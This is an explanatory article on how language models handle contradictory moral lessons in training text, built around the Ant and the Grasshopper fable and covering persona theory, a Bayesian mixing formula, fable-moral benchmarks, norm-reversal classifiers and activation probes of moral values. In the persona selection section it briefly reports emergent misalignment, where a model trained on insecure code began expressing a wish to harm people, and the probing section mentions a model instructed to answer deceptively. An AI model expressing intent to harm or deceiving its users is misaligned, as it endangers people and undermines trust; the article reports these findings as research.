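# How language models resolve contradictory moral lessons learned from stories

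## Opposing lessons in stories and how a model learns from them

In "The Ant and the Grasshopper," a fable traditionally credited to Aesop, an ant stores grain all summer while a grasshopper (a cicada in the Greek) sings. When winter comes, the hungry grasshopper begs from the ant, who refuses and tells it to dance. Most tellers draw the moral that people should work and save while they can, but others attack the ant's meanness or defend the grasshopper. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from collections of text so large that they very likely include many of these versions. A model trained on them is exposed to lessons in both thrift and generosity from nearly the same story, and it is not obvious which, if either, will guide its answers.

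### One plot, several morals

*The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Ashliman, 2016) collects twelve versions and related tales in English, most of which favor the ant. William Caxton warned in his 1484 version that whoever does no work will go cold and hungry. In the eighteenth century, Samuel Croxall compared youth to summer and old age to winter, and urged the young to store up for old age. In Joseph Jacobs's 1894 version, the starving grasshopper works out the moral for itself.

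*Zeus and the Ant*, translated by Gibbs (2002), is also an ancient fable, but it condemns the ant. In it, the ant was once a farmer who was unhappy with his own harvest and stole from his neighbours' crops. Zeus turned him into an insect, but he still goes around the fields collecting what other people have grown. This fable treats the gathering praised in the better-known fable as a form of theft.

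Roger L'Estrange, an English translator, printed both stories in 1692 and tried to reconcile them. He agreed that the grasshopper had only itself to blame, and he thought the ants were right to scold it. But he warned against passing off greed as thrift. He wrote that "the improvidence of my neighbour must not make me inhumane", and he thought the ants, who had plenty, should have fed the grasshopper anyway.

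Versions of the fable also disagree about whether the singer deserves a reward. Heald's *Song and Sustenance* examines medieval versions in which the insect sees itself as an unpaid performer. In Marie de France's telling, from the late twelfth century, the cricket says it entertained the other animals and now finds nobody willing to repay it. The medieval morals still side with the ant, because performing for others did not count as work. Later writers were kinder. The narrator of Maugham's short story *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (1924) admits that as a boy he sympathised with the grasshopper and stamped on ants. He then describes two brothers. George, a lawyer, saves a third of his income and does his duty for twenty-five years, while Tom borrows, gambles and dances, then inherits half a million pounds from an elderly fiancée. When George says it is not fair, the narrator bursts out laughing.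 Leo Lionni's picture book *Frederick* (1967) defends art more gently and directly. A field mouse gathers sunlight, colours and words while his family gathers food, and his poetry keeps them going when the food runs low in winter.

The plot raises two disputes, thrift against generosity and duty against art, and a reader can side with the ant in one and the singer in the other. L'Estrange thought the song worthless but still wanted the singer fed. Marie's cricket asks for payment rather than charity.

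In L'Estrange's main version, the ants refuse to give the grasshopper food, and the commentator condemns them for it. A learner that works from text alone could learn either to refuse or to give, depending on whether it copied the ants or the commentator. The number of tales in which a character shares food is therefore a poor guide to how many recommend sharing it.

### How a language model takes in a story

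Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset to change how the model behaves. Researchers also fine-tune finished models for experiments. Some developers add midtraining between pretraining and post-training, in which the model trains on selected documents.

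Predicting a story well means predicting what its characters will do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was given the opening of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has secretly been pursuing himself. In the model's continuation, David weighs friendship against ambition, chooses ambition, and writes a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of what David wants and of the sort of story the author is telling. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, call a character that a model can simulate in this way a persona. The Assistant is the persona that post-training makes the default in conversations with users.

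Training text can also affect a model's behaviour when the prompt does not mention it. This is called out-of-context learning, as opposed to in-context learning, where the relevant examples are in the prompt. In the standard demonstration, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had been given no examples of Pangolin doing so.

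Out-of-context reasoning is researchers' term for a model inferring something beyond what it read. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) includes cases where a model trains on many separate facts, learns the structure underlying them, and can then describe it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models identifying a hidden concept from training examples that were each too incomplete to reveal it. The same thing could plausibly happen with fables. A model could learn a general leaning toward thrift from hundreds of tales about ants, hens and careful farmers, then apply it to a question about a household budget without any of those tales coming up.

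### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model, a theory about language models, in February 2026, and they credit the underlying ideas to earlier writers. According to the theory, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, drawn from real people, fiction and accounts of AI systems, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, much of what a chatbot does should follow from the Assistant's traits.

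The formal version of the persona selection model is probabilistic. Pretraining gives the language model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example is evidence that adds weight to hypotheses that predicted the trained response and takes it away from those that predicted the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt continues to affect which version of the Assistant appears. Marks and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character across all contexts.

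According to the theory, a good way to predict the effect of a training example is to ask what sort of character would respond that way. The theory explains one experiment well, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying there were 38 US states. In the fable, a character who feeds the grasshopper might be generous, might think singing is real work, or might be unable to say no, and these three characters would give different advice about the next case.

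Some evidence from inside the models supports the theory. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. These directions formed early in pretraining, and adding them to the activity of the fully post-trained model still shifted its behaviour. This fits with the idea that post-training draws on characters already present in the model.

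A theory about plausible characters may be able to explain nearly any result after the fact. A commenter on the persona selection model post at LessWrong, an online forum, raised this objection using emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained to write insecure code may also start expressing a wish to harm people. The commenter argued that most programmers who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so the theory could have explained the opposite result as well. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples looked malicious rather than careless, and that nobody could have used the theory to explain the opposite of the bird-name result. The reply seems right about the bird names, but the commenter has a fair point about the insecure code. Predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence than either example.

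Another commenter proposed an experiment that would yield such predictions, on a problem similar to that of the fables. A model would first be trained on documents about two fictional assistants, John and Sam, who both like the beach but differ in their favourite sports and periods of art. It would then be trained to like the beach, and tested to see whether it also adopts John's other tastes or Sam's. The experiment could measure how many more documents about John are needed before the model reliably prefers John's football to Sam's basketball, and whether it matters which assistant comes first in training.

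Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the theory covers. They think a stricter view, on which fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses the model already had, is somewhat too strong. Part of their evidence comes from an experiment in which they wrote a user's message promising a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers if a coin came up heads and a harmful task if it came up tails. When the model completed the user's sentence, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model typically stayed near even across many versions of the test. If the model were only predicting text, the Assistant's preferences should not affect which side of the coin it predicts. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, adds that heavier post-training may make future systems less like personas. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports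 that stories containing only human characters can change the Assistant, which may conflict with the theory.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a neighbour who spent the summer playing in a band has run out of food and wants some of the user's. The model was trained on some stories whose moral is to refuse and others whose moral is to give. Training on both could leave it in any of four states.

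One lesson may override the other, so that the model gives the same advice however the user words the question. Perhaps that lesson was more common in the model's training text, or post-training favoured it.

The model may instead match frequencies. If 70% of the relevant tales teach thrift, it favours thrift about 70% of the time. Researchers often use this as a baseline. In the main experiments of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each problem appears in the training text twice, once with a correct answer and once with a corrupted one, so a model that reproduced frequencies would score exactly 0.5. Real models can come close to this. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes four small models fine-tuned on pairs of contradictory facts. Each model gave the two facts in a pair almost equal probability, for instance 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, whereas models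 trained without the contradiction gave the single fact a probability between 0.60 and 0.66. This result is for isolated facts and may not hold for a moral lesson spread across hundreds of differently worded stories.

A third possibility is that the model keeps both lessons and the prompt affects which one it acts on. The cues in the prompt that affect this may be morally irrelevant. A question phrased like a nursery tale might lead the model to follow the ant's lesson, and one that mentions a food bank might lead it to favor charity.

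The model may instead form a principle for when each lesson applies. L'Estrange's principle was to rebuke idleness but feed the hungry if you have enough to spare. A principle is easy to confuse with a blend, because under both the advice changes from prompt to prompt. To tell them apart, a researcher would vary the facts and the style of the prompt separately. If the model has L'Estrange's principle, its advice should change when the user's own stores are nearly empty, but not when the user writes in rhyme. The model should also apply the principle to situations that no tale in the training text described.

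### One formula for mixing lessons

A single equation can produce both frequency matching and dependence on context. Call each lesson k. Then

P(answer | prompt) = Σₖ P(k | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, k)

The probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities under each lesson, weighted by how strongly the prompt points to that lesson. The idea goes back to Xie and colleagues' *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assumed that a hidden concept generates each document, and asked how a model trained on such documents could infer the concept behind a new prompt. *PICLe* (2024) uses the same weighted average with personas in place of concepts.

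The weights come from Bayes' rule. P(k | prompt) is proportional to P(k), the share of training text that teaches lesson k, times P(prompt | k), how often such text contains what the prompt contains.

In an invented corpus, 70% of the tales teach thrift and 30% teach generosity. Characters give food away in 10% of the thrift tales and 90% of the generosity tales. If the prompt favours neither kind, the weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3, and the probability of giving is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. Characters also give food away in 34% of all the tales, so the model is matching frequencies.

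A cue, such as a mention of a shared table, might occur in 10% of thrift tales and 60% of generosity tales. Thrift tales with the cue then make up 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 of the corpus, and generosity tales with the cue make up 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. When the cue appears in the prompt, the weight on generosity is therefore 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72, and the probability of giving is 0.28 × 0.1 + 0.72 × 0.9, or about 0.68. The cue changes this probability without any further learning. The accompanying table adds two cases, one where the prompt makes clear that the cue is missing and one with a second, independent cue of the same strength.

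| What the prompt reveals | Weight on generosity | P(give) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| The cue is absent | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| The cue is present | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Two such cues are present | 0.94 | 0.85 |

A quarter of the tales contain the cue, so the weighted average of 0.68 (with the cue) and 0.23 (without it) is again 0.34. A model can thus match the corpus overall while its answers vary widely between prompts, and an experimenter who reports only the average would miss this variation.

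The method of choosing answers also affects the results. If researchers always take the model's most probable answer, it will refuse every time when its probability of giving is 0.34 and give every time when that probability is 0.68. If they test only neutral prompts, they can't distinguish this model from one in which thrift has overridden the opposing lesson.

A principle could enter the equation as an additional lesson whose recommendation depends on the facts of the case, but averaging lessons does not create one. If the training text contains only simple tales of thrift and simple tales of generosity, the equation produces probabilities between those the two lessons would give, and never L'Estrange's rule.

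The same arithmetic gives a first guess about fine-tuning if we treat each new example in which the Assistant gives food as evidence. Such an example is nine times as likely under generosity as under thrift, so two of them raise the weight on generosity from 0.30 to about 0.97 and the probability of giving to 0.88. Thrift keeps a weight of about 0.03, so two prompt cues that each favour it by six to one would bring the probability of giving back down to 0.49. Fine-tuning could instead change P(answer | prompt, k) itself, so that even the thrift characters share their grain. In that case no cue would bring the old refusals back, but the two kinds of change can look identical on prompts without such cues.

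The best evidence on how far real models behave like this comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 128 examples of a persona answering yes-or-no questions about itself, then asked it new ones. The five personas included a psychopath and a moral nihilist. As the examples accumulated, the model's answers moved slowly, then suddenly, then levelled off. Bayes' rule predicts this curve when evidence builds up for one of two hypotheses. The researchers could also shift the curve by adding a persona's direction to the model's internal activity, which they interpret as changing P(k). Their equation predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. However, they had to assume that each further example counts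 for less than the one before, so the table's figure for two cues is probably too high for a real model. Their personas also came from examples in the prompt, so the study doesn't show whether lessons absorbed from stories in training combine in the same way.

The equation is an idealisation. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), which applies it to confirmation bias, uses the mixture to describe a model's outputs without assuming that the model contains a separate component for each concept, such as thrift. Models also break the rules of exact Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian predictor that extends a sequence with its own guesses should not, on average, drift away from its original forecast, but *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments in which language models did. Reordering a set of examples can also change a model's answer, even when their order carries no information. *LLMs are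 Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures rule out exact equivalence, but shows that a model's predictions can still stay close to the Bayesian ones in total. How close they stay has to be measured for each model and task. The numbers in the worked example illustrate the mechanism and do not predict what any particular chatbot will tell the user about the neighbour.

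## Fables: which moral a model draws from a story

Many printed fables end by stating their moral, and a model can pick it up just by learning to predict that sentence. Most stories don't state a moral, so a model has to infer the lesson from the plot, and people often disagree about what the lesson is. Wu and Piper (2026) give the example of the ant fable in *Lessons Without Borders*. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, while a more collectivist reader may conclude that those with resources should share.

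### Matching fables to morals

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can take this step, using 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition, each with a moral. The fables average 133 words and the morals about 12. Some morals come from the original author and others from a later translator, so the "correct" answer is sometimes one commentator's opinion. For example, L'Estrange added the first moral to "The Wolf and the Raven" in 1692.

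The models read each fable and chose among five morals. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat and asks for her promised reward, and the wolf replies that she got her head back. The right answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." The researchers built the four wrong options in different ways:

- the moral of another fable with similar characters
- the moral of another fable, with adjectives describing this fable's characters worked in
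- a moral that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from the characters' traits alone
- a moral that GPT-4o wrote from the first tenth of the story

Five native English speakers checked the results, and the researchers replaced a moral or a wrong option in 152 fables. They also updated morals that reflected outdated values. This made the test fairer, but it removed some of the fables whose lessons clash with present-day opinion, which would have been especially useful for studying contradictions.

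The table shows percent accuracy on the main test and on two variants described below. The numbers in some model names are sizes in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Five options | True or false | "None of the others" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.4 | 31.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 | 63.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.8 | 74.1 | 26.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56.9 | 63.2 | 3.1 |
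| DeepSeek V3 | 70.6 | 81.3 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6 | 77.9 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7 | 76.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 81.3 | 30.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8 | 82.2 | 17.3 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 66.3 | 83.3 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 77.0 | 76.1 | 25.5 |

Guessing would score 20% on the main test, so the smallest models were not far above chance. Marcuzzo and colleagues conclude that model size matters more than the ability to reason at length before answering. The evidence is thin, because they tested only two reasoning models. One of them, DeepSeek R1, beat its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek V3, by six points.

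In nearly every model, the most common mistake was to choose the moral based on the story's opening. Mistral 7B chose it slightly more often than the right answer. A model that makes this mistake would do badly on rival versions of a fable, which often begin alike and differ only at the end.

These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones would probably score higher. Marcuzzo and colleagues warn that it will be hard to tell whether higher scores come from better reasoning or better memory. Models have very likely seen the famous fables and their morals many times. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which includes a similar five-option task, describes fables as unlike most pretraining text, and that may be true of the genre as a whole.

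### Reading the fable or remembering it

To test whether models were reading the fables or recalling them, Marcuzzo and colleagues altered the text. Swapping the characters for similar ones lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 84.0% to 82.2%, so it was not simply linking certain animals to certain morals. Accuracy fell more when the researchers added an empty sentence such as "It is what it is" to the start or end of a fable, along with a matching wrong option such as "Accept things as they are." With every alteration combined, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 71.7%.

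The researchers think this drop may be a sign of memorisation. It could equally be a sign of the opposite, since an extra line should not affect a model that recognised the fable and recited its moral. The drop does suggest that a stray sentence at the beginning or end of a story can influence the model's choice of moral more than the plot does.

In the true/false variant, the model judged each of the five morals separately. Four in five are wrong, so a model that always answered "false" would score 80%, and only four of the eleven models beat that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 92% of the correct morals, but nearly half of the morals it accepted were wrong. In the other variant, "None of the other options" replaced the correct moral. Even GPT-4o chose it only 30% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than guessing. GPT-4o had rejected about 21% of the morals it wrongly chose here when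 it judged them in the true/false test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rejected 38% of its own wrong choices. A model may therefore pick a moral from a list because it is the least bad option, even if it would not draw that lesson from the story unprompted.

The test most relevant to contradictory lessons was a preliminary one that the researchers left out of the benchmark because it was too easy. They had GPT-4o write an opposite for every moral in nearly the same words, so that "Appearances are deceptive" became "Appearances are truthful," and asked models to pick the original. GPT-4o was right 97.6% of the time with the fable and 89.8% without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 94.2% without the fable. Models can usually tell which of two opposite lessons is the conventional one without reading a story, so the test would be much harder with fables that teach the unconventional lesson.

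### The ant fable with two endings

Suppose a researcher writes two versions of the ant fable that differ only in what happens after the ant refuses to share.

In the first version, the grasshopper dies in the snow and the ant lives comfortably until spring. This supports the familiar moral that you should save in good times for bad ones.

In the second version, some bees take the grasshopper in. A thaw then floods the ant's nest and rots its grain. When the ant goes to the bees for help, they ask why they should feed someone who turned a neighbour away. This supports a different moral, that you should share while you have plenty because you may need help yourself.

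A model that recites "Prepare today for the needs of tomorrow" for both versions is right only about the first. The mistake is easy to miss because saving is still sensible advice in the second version and fits everything up to the last few sentences. But the ending is about the ant's refusal, which the recited moral doesn't cover.

A model that recites the familiar moral would get full marks on a test that used only the familiar version. With both versions it would score 50%, the same as a model that picked one of the two morals at random. It is better to score the versions as a pair and give credit only when both answers are right, because the reciting model would then score zero and the random one 25%.

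If a model also misreads the second version as another tale about thrift during training, such tales might strengthen the lesson they were meant to oppose. The fable tests can't show whether this happens, because they measure how a trained model answers questions, not what it learns from a story.

### Reversing the norm

In 2022, researchers tried a similar reversal on everyday norms. They started from *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 12,000 short narratives written by crowdworkers. Each narrative has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, a character's intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. Both actions achieve what the character wants, but only one respects the norm. Emelin and colleagues left controversial norms out of the prompts they gave the crowdworkers.

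Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, only to sort actions into moral and immoral. It was right 92% of the time when given the norm along with the action and 84% when given the action alone, so it could classify most actions correctly without the norm.

In *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022) tested whether classifiers would follow a reversed norm. For example, they changed "Not tipping your server is rude" to "You should not tip your server" and swapped which of the two actions was labelled moral. A third version made the behaviour optional, so both actions counted as moral. Human raters judged about 95% of a sample of 200 generated norms to be correct.

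After training only on the original norms, ALBERT, the best of the seven fine-tuned models, scored 94.2% on those norms but only 45.5% on the reversed ones, where a coin flip would score 50%. DistilBERT, the smallest, scored 78.0% and 22.1%. If the reversal had no effect on a classifier's answers, every answer that was right before would now be wrong, and vice versa. DistilBERT would then score 22.0% on the reversed norms, almost exactly what it got. ALBERT would score 5.8%, so the new wording must have changed some of its answers.

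When trained only on the reversed norms, ALBERT showed the opposite pattern, scoring 93.0% on the reversed norms and 27.8% on the originals. It learned the unconventional norms almost as well as the conventional ones, so any leaning from pretraining was easy to override.

After training on all three versions at once, ALBERT scored 90.8% on the original norms, 88.1% on the reversed ones and 99.6% on the optional ones. The pretrained model kept both the original and reversed norms and used the set given in the prompt. The same models without pretraining answered "moral" every time, though Kiehne and colleagues say that longer training might have helped them.

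This applies only partly to stories, because each of the classifier's examples specified which norm applied. A collection of fables has no such labels. In the two ant fables, the model has to infer the norm from the ending.

The 2022 classifiers had at most 2.7 billion parameters and could only choose a label, whereas a small current model can write the norm itself. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B the situation and actions from 1,000 *Moral Stories* narratives and asked for the norm behind each one. Another language model graded its answers against the original norms and gave them an average score of 0.80 out of 1, or 0.85 when the prompt included three worked examples.

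Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on scenarios in which someone follows a norm, breaks it or has not yet acted, to teach it to separate what people do from what they ought to do. Readers of the ant fable need the same skill to tell whether the story approves of the ant. After this training the model scored 0.83 on *Moral Stories*. But all the norms were conventional, so a model could do well by supplying the usual norm for the situation. The study did not repeat the 2022 reversal.

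### Whether the rarer lesson drops out

Wu and Piper asked models to write morals in their own words, so the models could give unusual ones. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and machine-translated each into all the countries' languages: Arabic, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hebrew, Hungarian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese and Swedish. For each of the 196 texts, three people from the matching country wrote a moral. Seven models did the same task while playing a native speaker who grew up in that country. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller open models (Gemma3, Phi3, Qwen3 and two sizes of Aya).

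The researchers then measured how close pairs of morals were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Morals that people wrote for the same story in different languages averaged about 0.42, while GPT-4o's averaged 0.68 and Gemini's 0.57. For one Dutch detective novel, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals mentioned justice. The human morals for the same book included the ideas that even experienced people can make mistakes and that you should trust your gut.

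A typical person's moral was also slightly closer to the morals GPT-4o and Gemini gave than to one given by another person from the same country. Wu and Piper suggest that the models' answers fall near the centre of the range of human answers. In a survey covering five of the stories, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, including those from their own culture. Training models on preferences like these may push them further toward the most widely shared moral.

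The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini label the values the morals expressed, using ten categories from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. By GPT-4o's labels, 17% of human morals expressed security, compared with 45% of GPT-4o's and 24% of Gemini's, and 13% expressed benevolence, compared with 33% and 27%. Pleasure and power each appeared in about 3% of the human morals and in even fewer of the models'. More than a third of the human morals fitted none of the ten values, compared with only 3% of the models'.

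The study probably overstates how much models settle contradictions by leaving out the rarer lesson, though they may often do this when giving a single default answer. The prompt told the models that the moral should reflect values "widely accepted in your culture," which encourages common answers. The comparison across languages was also between many different people and one model answering 14 times. People in the same country agreed with one another only slightly more than people in different countries did, so most of the variety the models lacked was between individuals rather than cultures.

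Dropping rare values also would not resolve the conflict between thrift and generosity. Saving for winter fits security and feeding a neighbour fits benevolence, and the models expressed both values more often than people did. The grasshopper's lesson, that a summer spent singing is worth something, is more likely to be lost.

Morals that share a value can still contradict each other. GPT-4o drew contradictory morals from the detective novel when the language and the imagined reader changed. Its Arabic moral was that people must always pursue justice by legal means, while its Swedish one was that justice sometimes requires taking the law into your own hands. A measure of similar meaning may rate these morals as close because both are about justice. One pair is not enough to tell how common such contradictions are.

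How a story is presented can also change how a model interprets it. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested how models interpret fictional stories that allude to historical events, and found that both the material around the story and the kind of reader the model was told to be could strongly affect the interpretation. A model that draws only the thrifty moral from the ant fable by default might therefore draw the generous one if prompted to read as a food-bank volunteer.

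## Inside the model: how opposing moral values are represented

A model that answers "work hard and save" after reading the fable of the ant and the grasshopper may have missed the grasshopper's side, or it may have represented both sides and favored the ant's. We can't tell which from the answer alone. Some researchers therefore study the numbers a model computes while it reads, to learn which moral values those numbers represent and which of those values affect what the model writes.

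### Reading a value from a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, each list has 2,048 numbers, which researchers can treat as the coordinates of a point in 2,048-dimensional space.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that separates two groups of these points. To find out whether a model represents sharing food, for example, a researcher could run sentences about sharing through the model, along with neutral sentences of similar length and structure, and record the activations h. The probe computes a score for each sentence:

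score = w · h + b

Here w is a list of 2,048 weights, one for each activation, and b sets the cut-off between the groups. Training adjusts w and b until sentences about sharing score high and neutral ones score low, while the language model stays the same. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

The weights also define the direction in activation space along which the score rises fastest. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0.

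An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but the model may not use it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the model's activations into thousands of features, then ranked these by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

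Researchers have to intervene to show that a direction affects a model's answers. They can remove the direction from the activations, or add more of it, which is called steering, and see whether the answers change. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a model may encode it in a form that no linear probe can read.

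### Six moral directions

Many of these studies take their list of values from Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed. According to the theory, human moral judgment draws on a few innate concerns, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, a later addition. It groups care, fairness and liberty together because they protect individuals, and the other three because they bind people together. Psychologists dispute this grouping, which does not hold up well across cultures. In the ant fable, feeding the grasshopper falls under care, and the singer's demand for payment falls under fairness. Thrift doesn't fit any of the six well.

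In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained one probe for each of the six foundations on OLMo-2 1B, then repeated the main tests on two larger models from the same developer. All three were base models. Each probe learned from 32 moral sentences and 32 matched neutral ones, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, though on only 16 test sentences.

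The directions of the six probes are more informative than their accuracy. The average cosine between the directions was 0.26, so they are distinct but have something in common. They would point nearly the same way if the model had only a general detector for moral language, and their cosines would be near zero if it treated the foundations as unrelated topics. Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for properties such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality, and their average cosine was only 0.013. What the moral probes share could still be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test for that.

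This overlap appeared within the first 5,000 training steps, before the probes reached full accuracy. The directions did not fall into the theory's two groups, but the test was too weak to rule the grouping out.

### Whether a dilemma probe shows tension or a verdict

Reblitz-Richardson then studied conflicts between pairs of foundations. Claude wrote 20 short dilemmas for each of the 15 possible pairs. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. A new probe for each pair learned to distinguish that pair's dilemmas from matched neutral sentences.

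The next step was to measure how much of each dilemma's direction came from its two foundations. The directions for care and authority span a plane, and the score is the squared length of the dilemma direction's projection onto that plane. It is 1 if the dilemma's direction lies in the plane and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. If the two foundation directions were perpendicular to each other, a dilemma with a cosine of 0.24 to each would score 2 × 0.24², or about 0.12.

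The actual average was 0.118, so about 88% of the dilemma's direction lay outside the plane. Planes built from two unrelated foundations gave 0.044, so the dilemma's own foundations explained 2.7 times as much. These figures use the best layer for each dilemma; averaged over all layers, the ratio was 2.3. The two foundations contributed almost equally, with a balance of 0.486, where 0.5 is perfectly even.

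Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment." If so, a base model trained on many versions of the ant fable might represent both thrift and generosity without resolving the conflict between them. But the probes could have given the same results if the model had resolved it.

The probes learned to separate dilemmas from neutral text, without labels for which side won. Suppose the model had settled all 20 care–authority dilemmas, ten for care and ten for authority. A "care wins" signal would be positive in half of them and negative in the other half, so it wouldn't help distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, and the probe would learn not to use it. The probe would still detect that every dilemma involves both care and authority, so the balance would come out near 0.5 even though the model had settled every dilemma.

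The probe might have picked up the model's verdict if the model had sided with care every time. But the direction for "care wins" doesn't have to resemble the direction for "this text is about care", so the verdict could be in the 88% that the foundations don't explain. The model also only read the sentences and never had to give a verdict, and Reblitz-Richardson averaged its activations over all the tokens in each sentence.

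The unexplained 88% is also weak evidence of tension. The foundation probes were trained on plain statements and the dilemma probes on miniature stories, and Reblitz-Richardson found that this difference in style accounts for much of the separation between the two sets of directions. In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the foundation directions from a published set of vignettes, and their cosines with the original directions for the same foundations were between 0.07 and 0.21. The square of the highest cosine is about 0.04, so more than 95% of each foundation's original direction was unexplained by the direction recomputed from the vignettes. Much of that is probably noise, because there were only five vignettes per foundation, but it shows that a large unexplained share can arise without any moral conflict.

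A better test would train the readout on which value the model's reply favors. Che and Wu (2026) did this with post-trained models in *Constitutional Value Potentials*. They wrote requests that put two values in conflict, such as helpfulness and avoiding harm in a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional. Another model scored how well each reply preserved each value. Che and Wu then tried to predict, from the activations at the end of the prompt, whether the reply would go against the value the instructions prioritized.

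Che and Wu measured success by how often the readout ranked a reply that broke the priority above one that kept it, where guessing gives 0.5. For three sizes of Qwen2.5, the readout scored between 0.79 and 0.88 before the model had written a word, while a classifier that saw only the text of the prompt scored about 0.7. Readouts trained in this way scored 0.73 to 0.79 on requests with no stated priority, where the text classifier scored close to 0.5.

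These models therefore leaned toward one value before they began to reply. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along such directions also shifted which value its replies favoured, by an average of 43 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3 points for random directions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) similarly found that they could often predict, before a reasoning model began to reason, whether it would call a software tool.

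According to *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe can recover a likely answer before the model has committed to it, so a leaning is not necessarily a decision. Che and Wu's models had also been trained as assistants, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's had not, so both could be right about the models they tested. Post-training might produce the leaning. Testing this would require training outcome readouts on a base model and its assistant version, using the same dilemmas.

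### Before and after post-training

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each. It examined how clearly the models represented five moral foundations, leaving out liberty, but not what happens when two foundations conflict.

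To find the direction for each moral foundation, Yu and colleagues averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios for that foundation, then subtracted the average for scenarios that break a social convention without being immoral. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, all five directions separated the labelled posts from the comparison posts better than chance, so pretraining alone is enough to produce some moral structure. However, the separation was often slight. On the same scale as Che and Wu's readouts, where 0.5 is guessing, the median was 0.56 for loyalty and 0.61 for authority, the clearest foundation.

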